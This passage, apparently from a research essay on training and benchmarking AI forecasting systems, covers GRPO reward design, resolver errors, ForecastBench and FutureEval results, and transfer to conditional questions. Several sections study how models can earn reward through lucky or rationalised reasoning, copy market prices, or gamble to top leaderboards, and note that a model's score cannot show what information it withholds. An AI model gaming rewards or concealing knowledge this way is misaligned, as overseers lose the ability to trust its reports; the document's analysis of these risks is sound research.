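The model then answers the same question several times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the reasoning and the final probability differ between attempts. For example, a model might answer the question about the Alzheimer's drug trial four times and give success a probability of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The developers reward each answer with one minus its Brier score.

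The usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each answer an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward. If the drug fails, the average reward is 0.79, so the forecast of 10% has an advantage of 0.99 − 0.79 = 0.20. The last column of the table shows the average advantage if the drug's true chance of success, given the evidence, was 30%.

| Forecast | Reward if drug fails | Advantage | Reward if drug succeeds | Advantage | Average advantage |
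|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | +0.20 | 0.19 | −0.40 | +0.02 |
| 30% | 0.91 | +0.12 | 0.51 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.04 | 0.75 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 70% | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.91 | +0.32 | −0.10 |

GRPO then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, making every word in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The adjustment is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

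If a model forecasts the chance of success at 10%, 30% and 70%, and 30% is accurate, the 10% forecast gets the most credit after a failure and the 70% forecast gets the most after a success. The accurate forecast does best only on average, so any single update teaches the model something slightly wrong. Training works only if these errors cancel out over many questions.

Comparing answers to the same question prevents an answer from getting credit merely because the question was easy. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that subtracting the group's average leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. With four answers, it makes the update a quarter smaller. However, if all four answers give the same probability, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome.

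The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, that is about 0.18 if the drug fails and 0.27 if it succeeds, so the division enlarges the advantages more when the drug fails. By a formula that Ye and colleagues derive, the model then learns from the group as if the drug's chance of success were about 22% instead of 30%. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that the division pushes models towards overconfidence, and more strongly if they are already very overconfident. When Ye and colleagues trained a model with and without the division, the division made its probabilities worse but barely changed how often its favoured outcome was right. A developer who uses a proper scoring rule can therefore still train a model to misstate its probabilities. Chandak and colleagues left the division out,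 and *Future-as-Label* does too.

### What the training runs achieved

Earlier work used outcomes less directly. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) had a model write several forecasts for each question, kept the ones that did well, and trained the model to imitate them. According to Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, a forecast passed this filter if it lay between the prediction market's price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% passed. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of about 10,000 questions from the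 prediction market Polymarket. This improved its Brier score from 0.214 to about 0.197, matching OpenAI's o1.

Chandak and colleagues required their model to answer open-ended questions and state the probability q that each answer was right. They adapted the Brier score so that a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². This reward gave the model little reason to guess on hard questions. If a model is 10% sure of its best guess, offering it raises its expected score by only 0.01. About 40% of the time, the model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence. Chandak and colleagues then added one point for every right answer, which raises the expected gain to 0.11 without changing which probability is best to report. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. A third model, trained with a reward for right answers that ignored confidence, became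 so overconfident that it scored worse than a model that reports zero confidence in every answer.

The final run used the combined reward on the 52,183 news questions and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, scored with the Brier score alone. On 302 test questions, the trained model had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model about 15 times its size. Its accuracy also improved, but some of the gain in Brier score came from lower confidence. For example, one question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025, and the correct answer was India. The untrained model answered South Korea with 85% confidence. A later version was also wrong, but with 60% confidence.

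*Future-as-Label*, a paper Turtel co-wrote, used far fewer questions. It trained the larger Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions, with four forecasts per question and the logarithmic score as the reward. On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from 0.22 to 0.10. It also beat Qwen3-235B, a model seven times its size, which scored 0.211. But before training, it was barely better than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. If 30% of the questions resolved yes, a model could have scored 0.21 by answering 30% every time. In that case, learning the base rate could account for about half of the improvement, and the rest would have required telling likely events from unlikely ones.

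Ye and colleagues tested which skills training improves. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search for news and forecast 1,028 events, many of them at several dates before resolution, for a total of 3,965 forecasting tasks. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, the model improved from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when it forecast each training event only once. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model scored better by about 0.06. Articles the trained model found improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, which is the skill people would want to carry over to questions without outcomes.

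A model can become better calibrated and still forecast poorly. Afifi and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2,113 Polymarket questions that the market had priced between 10% and 90%, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 test questions, its Brier score was 0.254 (lower is better), slightly better than those of Claude Opus 4.5 and three other commercial models. But answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the market's prices scored 0.189.

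### Rewarding outcomes or probabilities

Ideally, a model would be rewarded for matching an event's true probability. Nobody knows that probability for real events, so the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) used school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 as a substitute. One version of a small model got more reward the closer it came to the right number, as if the true probability were known. For a second version, Levy treated the right number as the percentage chance of a yes, drew a yes or no at random with that chance, and rewarded the model for being close to 100 after a yes or 0 after a no. A third version was rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly.

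After 512 problems, the first version scored about 0.75 for correctness, the second 0.65 and the third 0.675. Levy concludes that the noise in outcomes was usually "actively harmful", but the evidence for that is weak. The standard deviation between runs of the second version was 0.025, so it scored about four standard deviations below the first version but only one below the third. Training on 512 noisy outcomes is also a small test, since by the previous section's calculation it takes about 320 questions just to tell a forecaster who always says 70% from one who always says 60%. Levy also used the original GRPO, which includes the division that distorts probabilities. In a note added in October 2026, Levy expresses regret about this and says it weakens the thesis's outcome-based results.

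Levy also trained models on the outcomes of real questions from Metaculus and Manifold, and they ended up answering 50% to everything. Training on market prices worked better. Levy rewarded models for matching the current prices of the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions, and measured performance by the average logarithmic score a model would be expected to get if those prices were the true probabilities. The smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, passing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at −0.62.

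These scores measure agreement with traders and don't directly measure accuracy. If traders share a mistake, a model trained this way learns to repeat it. Training on human approval has the same problem, although traders at least lose money when they are wrong.

### Noise, memory and easy rewards

Lee and colleagues suggest training a model on market prices for rare kinds of event, such as presidential elections, and on outcomes for common ones. For a single event with a 70% chance, the outcome of 0 or 1 misses the true probability by 70 or 30 percentage points, so even a rough market price is usually a better guide. Over many similar events, luck averages out but a bias that traders share does not. If prices are always 10 points too high, the average outcome becomes the better guide after about 21 independent events. Lee and colleagues add that a model trained only on prices would have difficulty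 forecasting better than the market.

Another difficulty is that a model that remembers how an event turned out can answer without searching for evidence or reasoning about it. Developers can therefore mostly use only events after the model's training cutoff, and each new model with a later cutoff makes more of the old questions useless. They could train an older model instead, but it would be less capable and know less about the present.

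Lee and colleagues suggest getting around this by training on past facts that models remember poorly, especially comparisons. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on 7,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair performed better. It then judged 77% of 1,500 newer pairs correctly, while existing models without this training did no better than chance. A more speculative suggestion is to invent alternative histories. Developers would pick a past date when an outcome was uncertain and have a model write fake news reports leading to the opposite result. They would include real and invented outcomes in proportion to their estimated chances at that date, so that the model being trained did not learn to expect unlikely events too often. That model might also learn any false assumptions in the fake reports about how events unfold.

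Forecasting rewards are also easy to earn without good reasoning, because any argument can end in "10%", whereas a wrong argument rarely leads to the right answer to a hard mathematics problem. In the worked example, if the drug failed, an answer that reached 10% because the drug's name sounded unlucky would get the largest advantage, and the update would make that reasoning more likely. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach models to rationalize it, and that in some set-ups rewards based only on outcomes may encourage base-rate answers.

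This makes training on outcomes less likely to pick out good methods of reasoning, because the reward goes to the whole answer, whether its reasoning was sound or lucky. Lee and colleagues propose having another model grade the reasoning, which brings back the problem of judges who prefer what sounds convincing. They also propose asking related questions. For example, a model that predicts an election winner might also have to predict October's polls and whether two candidates will form an alliance. The model is less likely to answer all three well by luck, and each answer can be checked against what happens.

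### How many independent lessons?

Luck may not average out if outcomes are correlated, and Shulman warned that the outcomes of large events often are. In another example from his 80,000 Hours interview, a model learns from a question about quantum mechanics and is then asked whether nuclear weapons exist, but the first answer partly reveals the second. A developer can generate millions of separate games of Go, but Shulman says a model would need to observe billions of planets with different economies to learn macroeconomics equally well.

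A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. If every pair among n outcomes has correlation ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of just 0.01, a million questions are worth about 100 independent ones, and no number of further questions can raise the total above 100. Real questions don't all share one correlation. Two football matches may have almost nothing to do with each other, while a hundred questions about inflation in different countries may nearly all depend on the same oil price.

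The training sets described above also cover short periods. The *Future-as-Label* questions come from seven months of forecasts, and Ye and colleagues' questions come from another seven. A model trained on questions from a boom could learn that companies usually meet their targets, and nothing in its training data would show that this fails in a recession. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing questions that are less correlated with one another and finding ways to use older data. Shulman thinks training on long-range questions about the wider world might still help a model apply the intelligence it already has, but could not build its basic abilities the way millions of Go games can.

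### Automated question writing and its mistakes

Training at this scale depends on machines to write the questions and look up the answers. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested how well AI systems do both jobs. They started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. AI agents that could search the web turned these into 14,073 draft questions with precise resolution rules. Other agents then checked the drafts. A question was kept only if the checker rated it "great" for both quality and clarity and judged that an agent could "very certainly" resolve it. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, on subjects such as drug approvals, court cases and hurricanes.

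The questions were about events in the last months of 2025. In January 2026, three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 was added for the 131 questions where the three disagreed. About 29% of the questions resolved yes, close to the usual rate on Metaculus.

A human forecaster then carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions. Three had no valid answer, two because the named source did not publish the necessary data and one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous, with a plausible range of 92% to 99%, compared with about 92% on Metaculus. A separate group of experts rejected a larger share, 12 of 149 questions, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The automatic resolver made four mistakes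 on the 100 questions. It recorded one false yes and one false no, and it answered two questions that had no valid answer. This gives an estimated accuracy of about 95%, with a plausible range of 90% to 98%. Checking every question by hand would have taken about 325 hours, at an average of 13 minutes each.

If a resolver reverses a share e of the outcomes at random, a model that learns perfectly from its records will report p + e(1 − 2p) for an event whose true probability is p. Two reversals in 100 make e about 0.02. A 50% forecast then stays the same and a 70% forecast falls to 69.2%, so the effect is small for most questions. But a 1% forecast rises to about 3%, which matters to anyone who wants forecasts of rare disasters. Wrong records also make individual training updates more erratic, especially under the logarithmic score. *Future-as-Label* limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.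 Even with that limit, a 99.9% forecast that the resolver wrongly marks as a miss gets a penalty ten times as large as a 50% forecast does, compared with four times as large under the Brier score.

Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones because more data does not remove them. Bosse and colleagues found that the Gemini agents could treat a lack of search results as proof that nothing had happened. That is reasonable for a US attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported. It failed on a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because the answer required searching a database. Suppose 30% of such obscure events happen and the resolver misses one in five of them. A model trained on the resulting records will learn to predict a rate of 24%.

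*Future-as-Label* describes resolution errors as noise because the resolver never sees the forecasts. This stops a model from influencing the resolver, but the model can still learn to match any consistent errors the resolver makes. A test that used the same resolver would reward the model for matching them.

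## How accurate are AI forecasters now, and can the scores be trusted?

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as the best people, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, though they have done worse on conditional ones. Most of these are specialised systems, in which a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude does the reasoning and a program around it directs the research. Alexander estimates that general models on their own are about six months behind. Much of the evidence comes from two public benchmarks, ForecastBench and FutureEval, and forecasters disagree about how much of this evidence reflects the systems' own judgement.

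### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions about future events. Half are market questions, which come from four forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data on topics like share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict.

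The human forecasts in the comparison come from 39 "superforecasters", Tetlock's word for people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments, who answered ForecastBench questions once, on 21 July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts every score for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, explains that for market questions, ForecastBench takes a forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market price's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench uses a statistical model to estimate their difficulty.

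ForecastBench then adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the result to an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score))

For the superforecasters, this gives 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always answered 50% would score 50. The average difficulty changes as more questions resolve, so the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August although their forecasts had not changed. Index scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same date.

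The overall index gives market and dataset questions equal weight. In October, Harford (2026) reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general models without special tuning just over 61. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% probability to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that did not would also score 68.9. Harford notes that this is much better than guessing but far from perfect.

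### A tie with the superforecasters of 2024

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning before it gives a probability.

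The institute calculated a p-value for each system, which is the chance that superforecasters would lead by at least as much as they did if the system were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. A test with too few questions can also produce a high p-value, so these results do not show that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters. Half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from those 57 market questions, and it takes about 80 to tell a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 90%.

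Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in its reply *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares constantly improving AI forecasters with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The human forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas in earlier randomised trials, by the company's account, teams consistently did better than individuals. Good Judgment also thinks some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

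The age of the human forecasts would do little harm if the difficulty adjustment worked perfectly. Dominus checked whether the mix of market questions in 2024 had favoured either side, and found that correcting for it would improve the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. But adjusting for difficulty cannot account for the AI tools that human forecasters now use, and the institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. A more serious limitation is that the superforecasters worked alone, so the benchmark does not compare AI systems with the best forecasts people can make.

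Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes another objection, from a superforecaster who took part in a survey the institute published in February 2026. The superforecaster pointed out that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance. Chance could help explain a single system's narrow lead, but it is a poor explanation for the results on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in July. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above them.

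The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, and in October Harford said the institute was still gathering the forecasts. Good Judgment expects another one-off round to provide only a newer comparison that will again go out of date. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people and machines both update their forecasts on questions that decision makers choose.

### Professionals against bots

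FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, already meets some of these demands. Metaculus pays ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, to answer the same questions as the AI systems. In spring 2026 the two groups had 99 questions in common, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The AI systems could not see those forecasts and had only the last hour and a half to answer.

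Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on 198 other questions, then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

so zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals gave more probability to what happened. The table combines the spring analysis with the summer figures from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its third column converts each average score into the extra probability that the professionals typically gave to the actual outcome.

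| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals' advantage | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 12% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 19% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 22% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | No |

An advantage of 22% is the difference between saying 50% and saying 61% about something that then happens, while an advantage of 0.3% is the difference between 50% and 50.13%. The summer p-value was 0.935, so if bots and professionals were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 94% of the time. The spring result gives a better idea of the remaining uncertainty. Its 95% confidence interval, −4.87 to 2.37, is consistent with a modest professional lead or a smaller bot lead, but not with a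 gap like the one in 2025. In July, before Metaculus published its spring analysis in September, Good Judgment's reply could still cite Metaculus's professionals as winning every season "by a large margin".

Individual rankings show a similar pattern, though they depend more on luck. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. In spring, the bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and slightly better on numerical ones, but each of these groups was small. Adding weaker bots to the team lowered its score, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

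The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest of about fifty questions, open to anyone. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The blog also reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Fifty questions are too few to rank the leaders reliably, but de Neufville, who wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, has now changed that view.

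### What the market price is worth

The price on a prediction market serves as the crowd's probability. Every ForecastBench market question includes this price, recorded ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus therefore calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting those prices unchanged. In August 2026, that forecaster would have scored 70.93 on the market index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the prices would have.

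ForecastBench also ran its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored higher still. These models lacked the search tools that tournament entrants can use, and the result does not show how Cassi's system would do without the price.

Dominus reports that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts did significantly worse than the price the forecasters were given, and that none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The first result is slightly unfair because the test used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price in the prompt. A system could do significantly worse than that newer price and still have improved on the one it was given.

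Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the due-date price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before correcting for the number of tests. Dominus considers the uncorrected figures fair because other people had already singled out both. That argument is good for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was leading the same table. Cassi's measured advantage of 0.022 is substantial if it is real. A forecast that differs from the true probability by d adds d² to the expected Brier score, so a forecaster who always knew the true probability would gain 0.022 over prices that were typically wrong by about 15 percentage points.

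In one anonymous entry, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. This doesn't prove copying, because about half of all market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and on those questions a good forecaster working independently would often arrive at nearly the same number.

Good Judgment summarises a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions as well as the market did. According to its explanation for one forecast, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment adds that superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut in September 2025 at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. One correct forecast is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement, because the market also expected the cut.

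Whether a system copied its forecast matters little to someone who only wants an accurate one. It does matter for the proposal to use forecasts as a test of honest answers, because an overseer who has a good market price can already check the forecast, at least roughly, against that price. If the system's forecast is 34% and the market price is 36%, the outcome confirms only that the system can repeat what people already believed. Repeating what people believe would be useless or worse on the cause of Alzheimer's disease, where no market price exists and the expert consensus may be mistaken.

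*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* proposes that ambitious benchmarks show systems the market price and measure how much they improve on it. An experimenter could also use questions that no market covers. FutureEval comes closer to this by hiding the professionals' forecasts, but its bots can search the web, and some of its questions also appear on Metaculus's main site, where other people forecast them.

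### Leaks, odd questions and lucky bets

Outcomes cannot leak in either live benchmark, because nobody knows them when the systems answer. Many earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters relied on backtests, which are tests on past events. *Pitfalls* describes several ways answers can leak into backtests, besides the unreliable search results mentioned earlier.

The choice of questions can give away the answers when a test includes only questions that have already resolved. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and researchers put the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the date of the test can infer that the answer is no. Similarly, if every question in a set had resolved by January 2024, and one asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be yes. At least 3.8% of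 the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another had this flaw.

Questions that a model writes from old news can also reveal their answers, as they do in training. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened. On yes-or-no questions from the same dataset, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time, apparently by using such clues.

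A model's training data may also include events after its stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 denied having information about any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They add that this might have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a November meeting in October.

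Live benchmarks avoid these leaks, but their questions can still be unrepresentative. Polymarket's users favour cryptocurrency prices and sport, and Manifold's users ask many personal questions, such as whether they will go to the gym. ForecastBench draws a large share of its dataset questions from a database of armed conflicts and writes them from a few templates. *Pitfalls* finds little evidence that doing well on such sets carries over to forecasting in general. FutureEval's questions are more varied, but all resolve within months.

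The same paper describes how a forecaster can reach the top of a leaderboard by basing every answer on one guess about the world. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that two parties are equally likely to win. Each event has a 90% chance of happening if the first party wins and a 10% chance if the second wins. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler assumes the first party will win and says 90% every time. The gambler scores 0.09 if the guess is right and 0.73 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.41.

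The gambler still expects a worse score, because the scoring rule is proper. But the election happens only once, so if ten systems gamble, five on each party, and ten others are honest, a gambler will almost certainly come first. The winner of one 2022 forecasting competition described choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. *Pitfalls* doubts that current models are consistent enough to follow such a strategy, but a model that is merely overconfident about one big event would benefit in the same way. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods with different major events. FutureEval chose its bot team using other questions from the same months, so a lucky assumption about those months could have helped a bot qualify and then score well. Close results in two successive seasons are therefore more convincing than either alone.

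### Answers that people could not have produced

The oversight experiments described earlier need questions on which an AI system knows more than its supervisors. If the supervisors are members of the public, there are now many such questions, because the best systems score about 69 on ForecastBench and ordinary people score about 63. An experimenter would also have to withhold the market prices.

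No benchmark yet shows an AI system clearly beating the best human teams, so none shows that developers can elicit better forecasts than those teams could make. The systems' main advantage so far seems to be how much work they can do. De Neufville reports that Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another, and that a model can do in half an hour research that would take de Neufville a week. Few people would do this much work for one forecast, but they could, and they can check a system's work by retracing its steps.

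AI may also have little room to improve on the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. If they are right, such questions cannot test whether developers can get far better answers from AI than people could give, because no far better answers exist. According to the blog, the evidence should be decisive within two years. A tie in 2026 does not favor either side, since both would have predicted it.

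When an AI system ties with superforecasters, we also can't tell how much information it is withholding, because its score shows only that it has at least enough to match them.

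## Do accuracy and calibration carry over to other kinds of question?

Most of the scores in the previous section come from questions that resolve within a few months. The same systems can be relied on for questions about causes, untried policies and the distant future only if there is transfer, where skills or habits from the training questions carry over to other kinds of question. The evidence for transfer gets thinner as the questions get further from ordinary forecasting.

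### From news events to exam questions

The most direct evidence comes from a small model that Chandak and colleagues trained on questions written from news articles. They tested it on three benchmarks that don't involve forecasting. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro test reasoning across academic subjects. The model's calibration improved on all three. Chandak and colleagues suggest using the model's confidence to reduce false answers, for example by having it reply "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10%.

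This habit is useful, but it may be the easiest one to transfer. Suppose a model gets 20% of a set of factual questions right while claiming 80% confidence in every answer. If forecasting training teaches it to claim 50% instead, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy falls from 60 percentage points to 30, even though it has learned nothing about which of its answers are right. The news-trained model did become less confident on some questions it got wrong, such as the earlier tariff question. A stricter test would lower the untrained model's confidence by a fixed rule and then compare the two models. Any remaining advantage for the trained model would show that it had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

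Accuracy seems to carry over less easily, even between two formats of forecasting question. Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 20,000 open-ended questions, another on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, and a third on 10,000 of each. On their open-ended version of the Brier score, where higher is better, the original model scored −0.009. Open-ended training raised this to 0.086 and mixed training to 0.065, but yes-or-no training raised it only to 0.004. Open-ended training alone did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The comparison is imperfect because the yes-or-no training questions came from the prediction market Manifold and covered the past five years, so the model may already have known many of the answers.

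The gains also varied by subject. On questions written from the *Guardian*, accuracy rose from 22% to 33% for world news but stayed at 43% for sport. There were only 20 world news questions and 37 sport questions, so luck could explain the difference. The model also improved on questions from news outlets it had not seen in training, and on 86 questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark.

Questions that resolve as late as 2028 have no outcomes yet, so Chandak and colleagues checked whether the model's probabilities for them were consistent with one another. For example, the chances that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. After training, inconsistency fell by 44% on a measure based on how much a trader could gain from the contradictions, and by 19% on a second, statistical measure.

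Consistent probabilities can still be wrong, and a forecaster can pass many of these checks without knowing anything. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes both the check just described and a check that "A and B" is no more likely than A alone. They fail checks that involve a conditional probability, because the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A should equal the chance of both, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The trained model improved least on the two checks built on this rule. The trading measure fell by 23% and the statistical measure by 3% on the simpler check, and by 13% and about zero on the other. Some of the improvement on other checks may therefore have come from more cautious answers, and conditional questions seem to need a skill that this training barely improved.

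### Weak teachers and easy lessons

Alignment researchers studied related kinds of transfer before they had much evidence from forecasting. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, to imitate people supervising AI more capable than themselves. GPT-4 usually did better than the weaker model. With a training method that reinforced its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. It recovered much less of its ability when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues found that models trained on correct answers to easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

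More recently, Anthropic gave AI systems the problem of weak-to-strong supervision to research, to find out whether language models could help with alignment research.

The forecasting proposal resembles the easy-to-hard experiments more closely than the weak-teacher ones, because outcomes are correct answers, while a weak teacher's labels contain mistakes. But easy and hard science questions share a subject, and both have answers that an experimenter can look up. Going from forecasting drug trials to weighing cures against prevention is a bigger change than going from school physics to university physics.

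### If A, how likely is B?

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Such questions matter more to decision makers than ordinary forecasts do, because decision makers want to know what will follow from each option. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before his November 2026 article and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the concept. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the current systems were still worse than top superforecasters, but would not guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person.

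Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may not tell a decision maker what a choice would cause. In Alexander's example, set in 2025, the question is whether a weak economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. Voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and the slump may then continue. The table gives invented probabilities for a world in which the election has no effect on the economy.

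| Economy in 2026 | Chance of this | Chance the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The Democrats win 60% of the time, and a Democratic win comes before a bad 2027 economy 32% of the time:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32

So if the Democrats win, the chance of a bad economy is 0.32 / 0.60, or about 53%. If they lose, it is 0.13 / 0.40, or about 33%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a Democratic win has no effect on the economy in this example, despite the 20-point gap. If someone chose the winner and left the other causes alone, the chance of a bad economy would be 45% either way, the average of 70% and 20%. The state of the economy in 2026 is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together when neither affects the other.

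A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for reporting 53% and 33%, so training a model on the outcomes of conditional questions would teach it to report those numbers. The model would be answering the question as written honestly and accurately, but it would mislead anyone who read the answer as a claim about cause and effect. In the Alzheimer's questions, likewise, if patients who take a certain drug decline more slowly, that may be because doctors prescribe it to healthier people.

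The experts Alexander consulted suggested building causal forecasts from many conditional ones. In the example, a system would forecast the 2027 economy for each combination of the 2026 economy and the election winner, then compare winners with the 2026 economy held fixed and find no difference. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human forecaster but not for an AI system. The method works only if the variables include every important common cause. Also, only one of the 1,024 combinations will happen, so nobody can check most of the forecasts behind the answer against outcomes.

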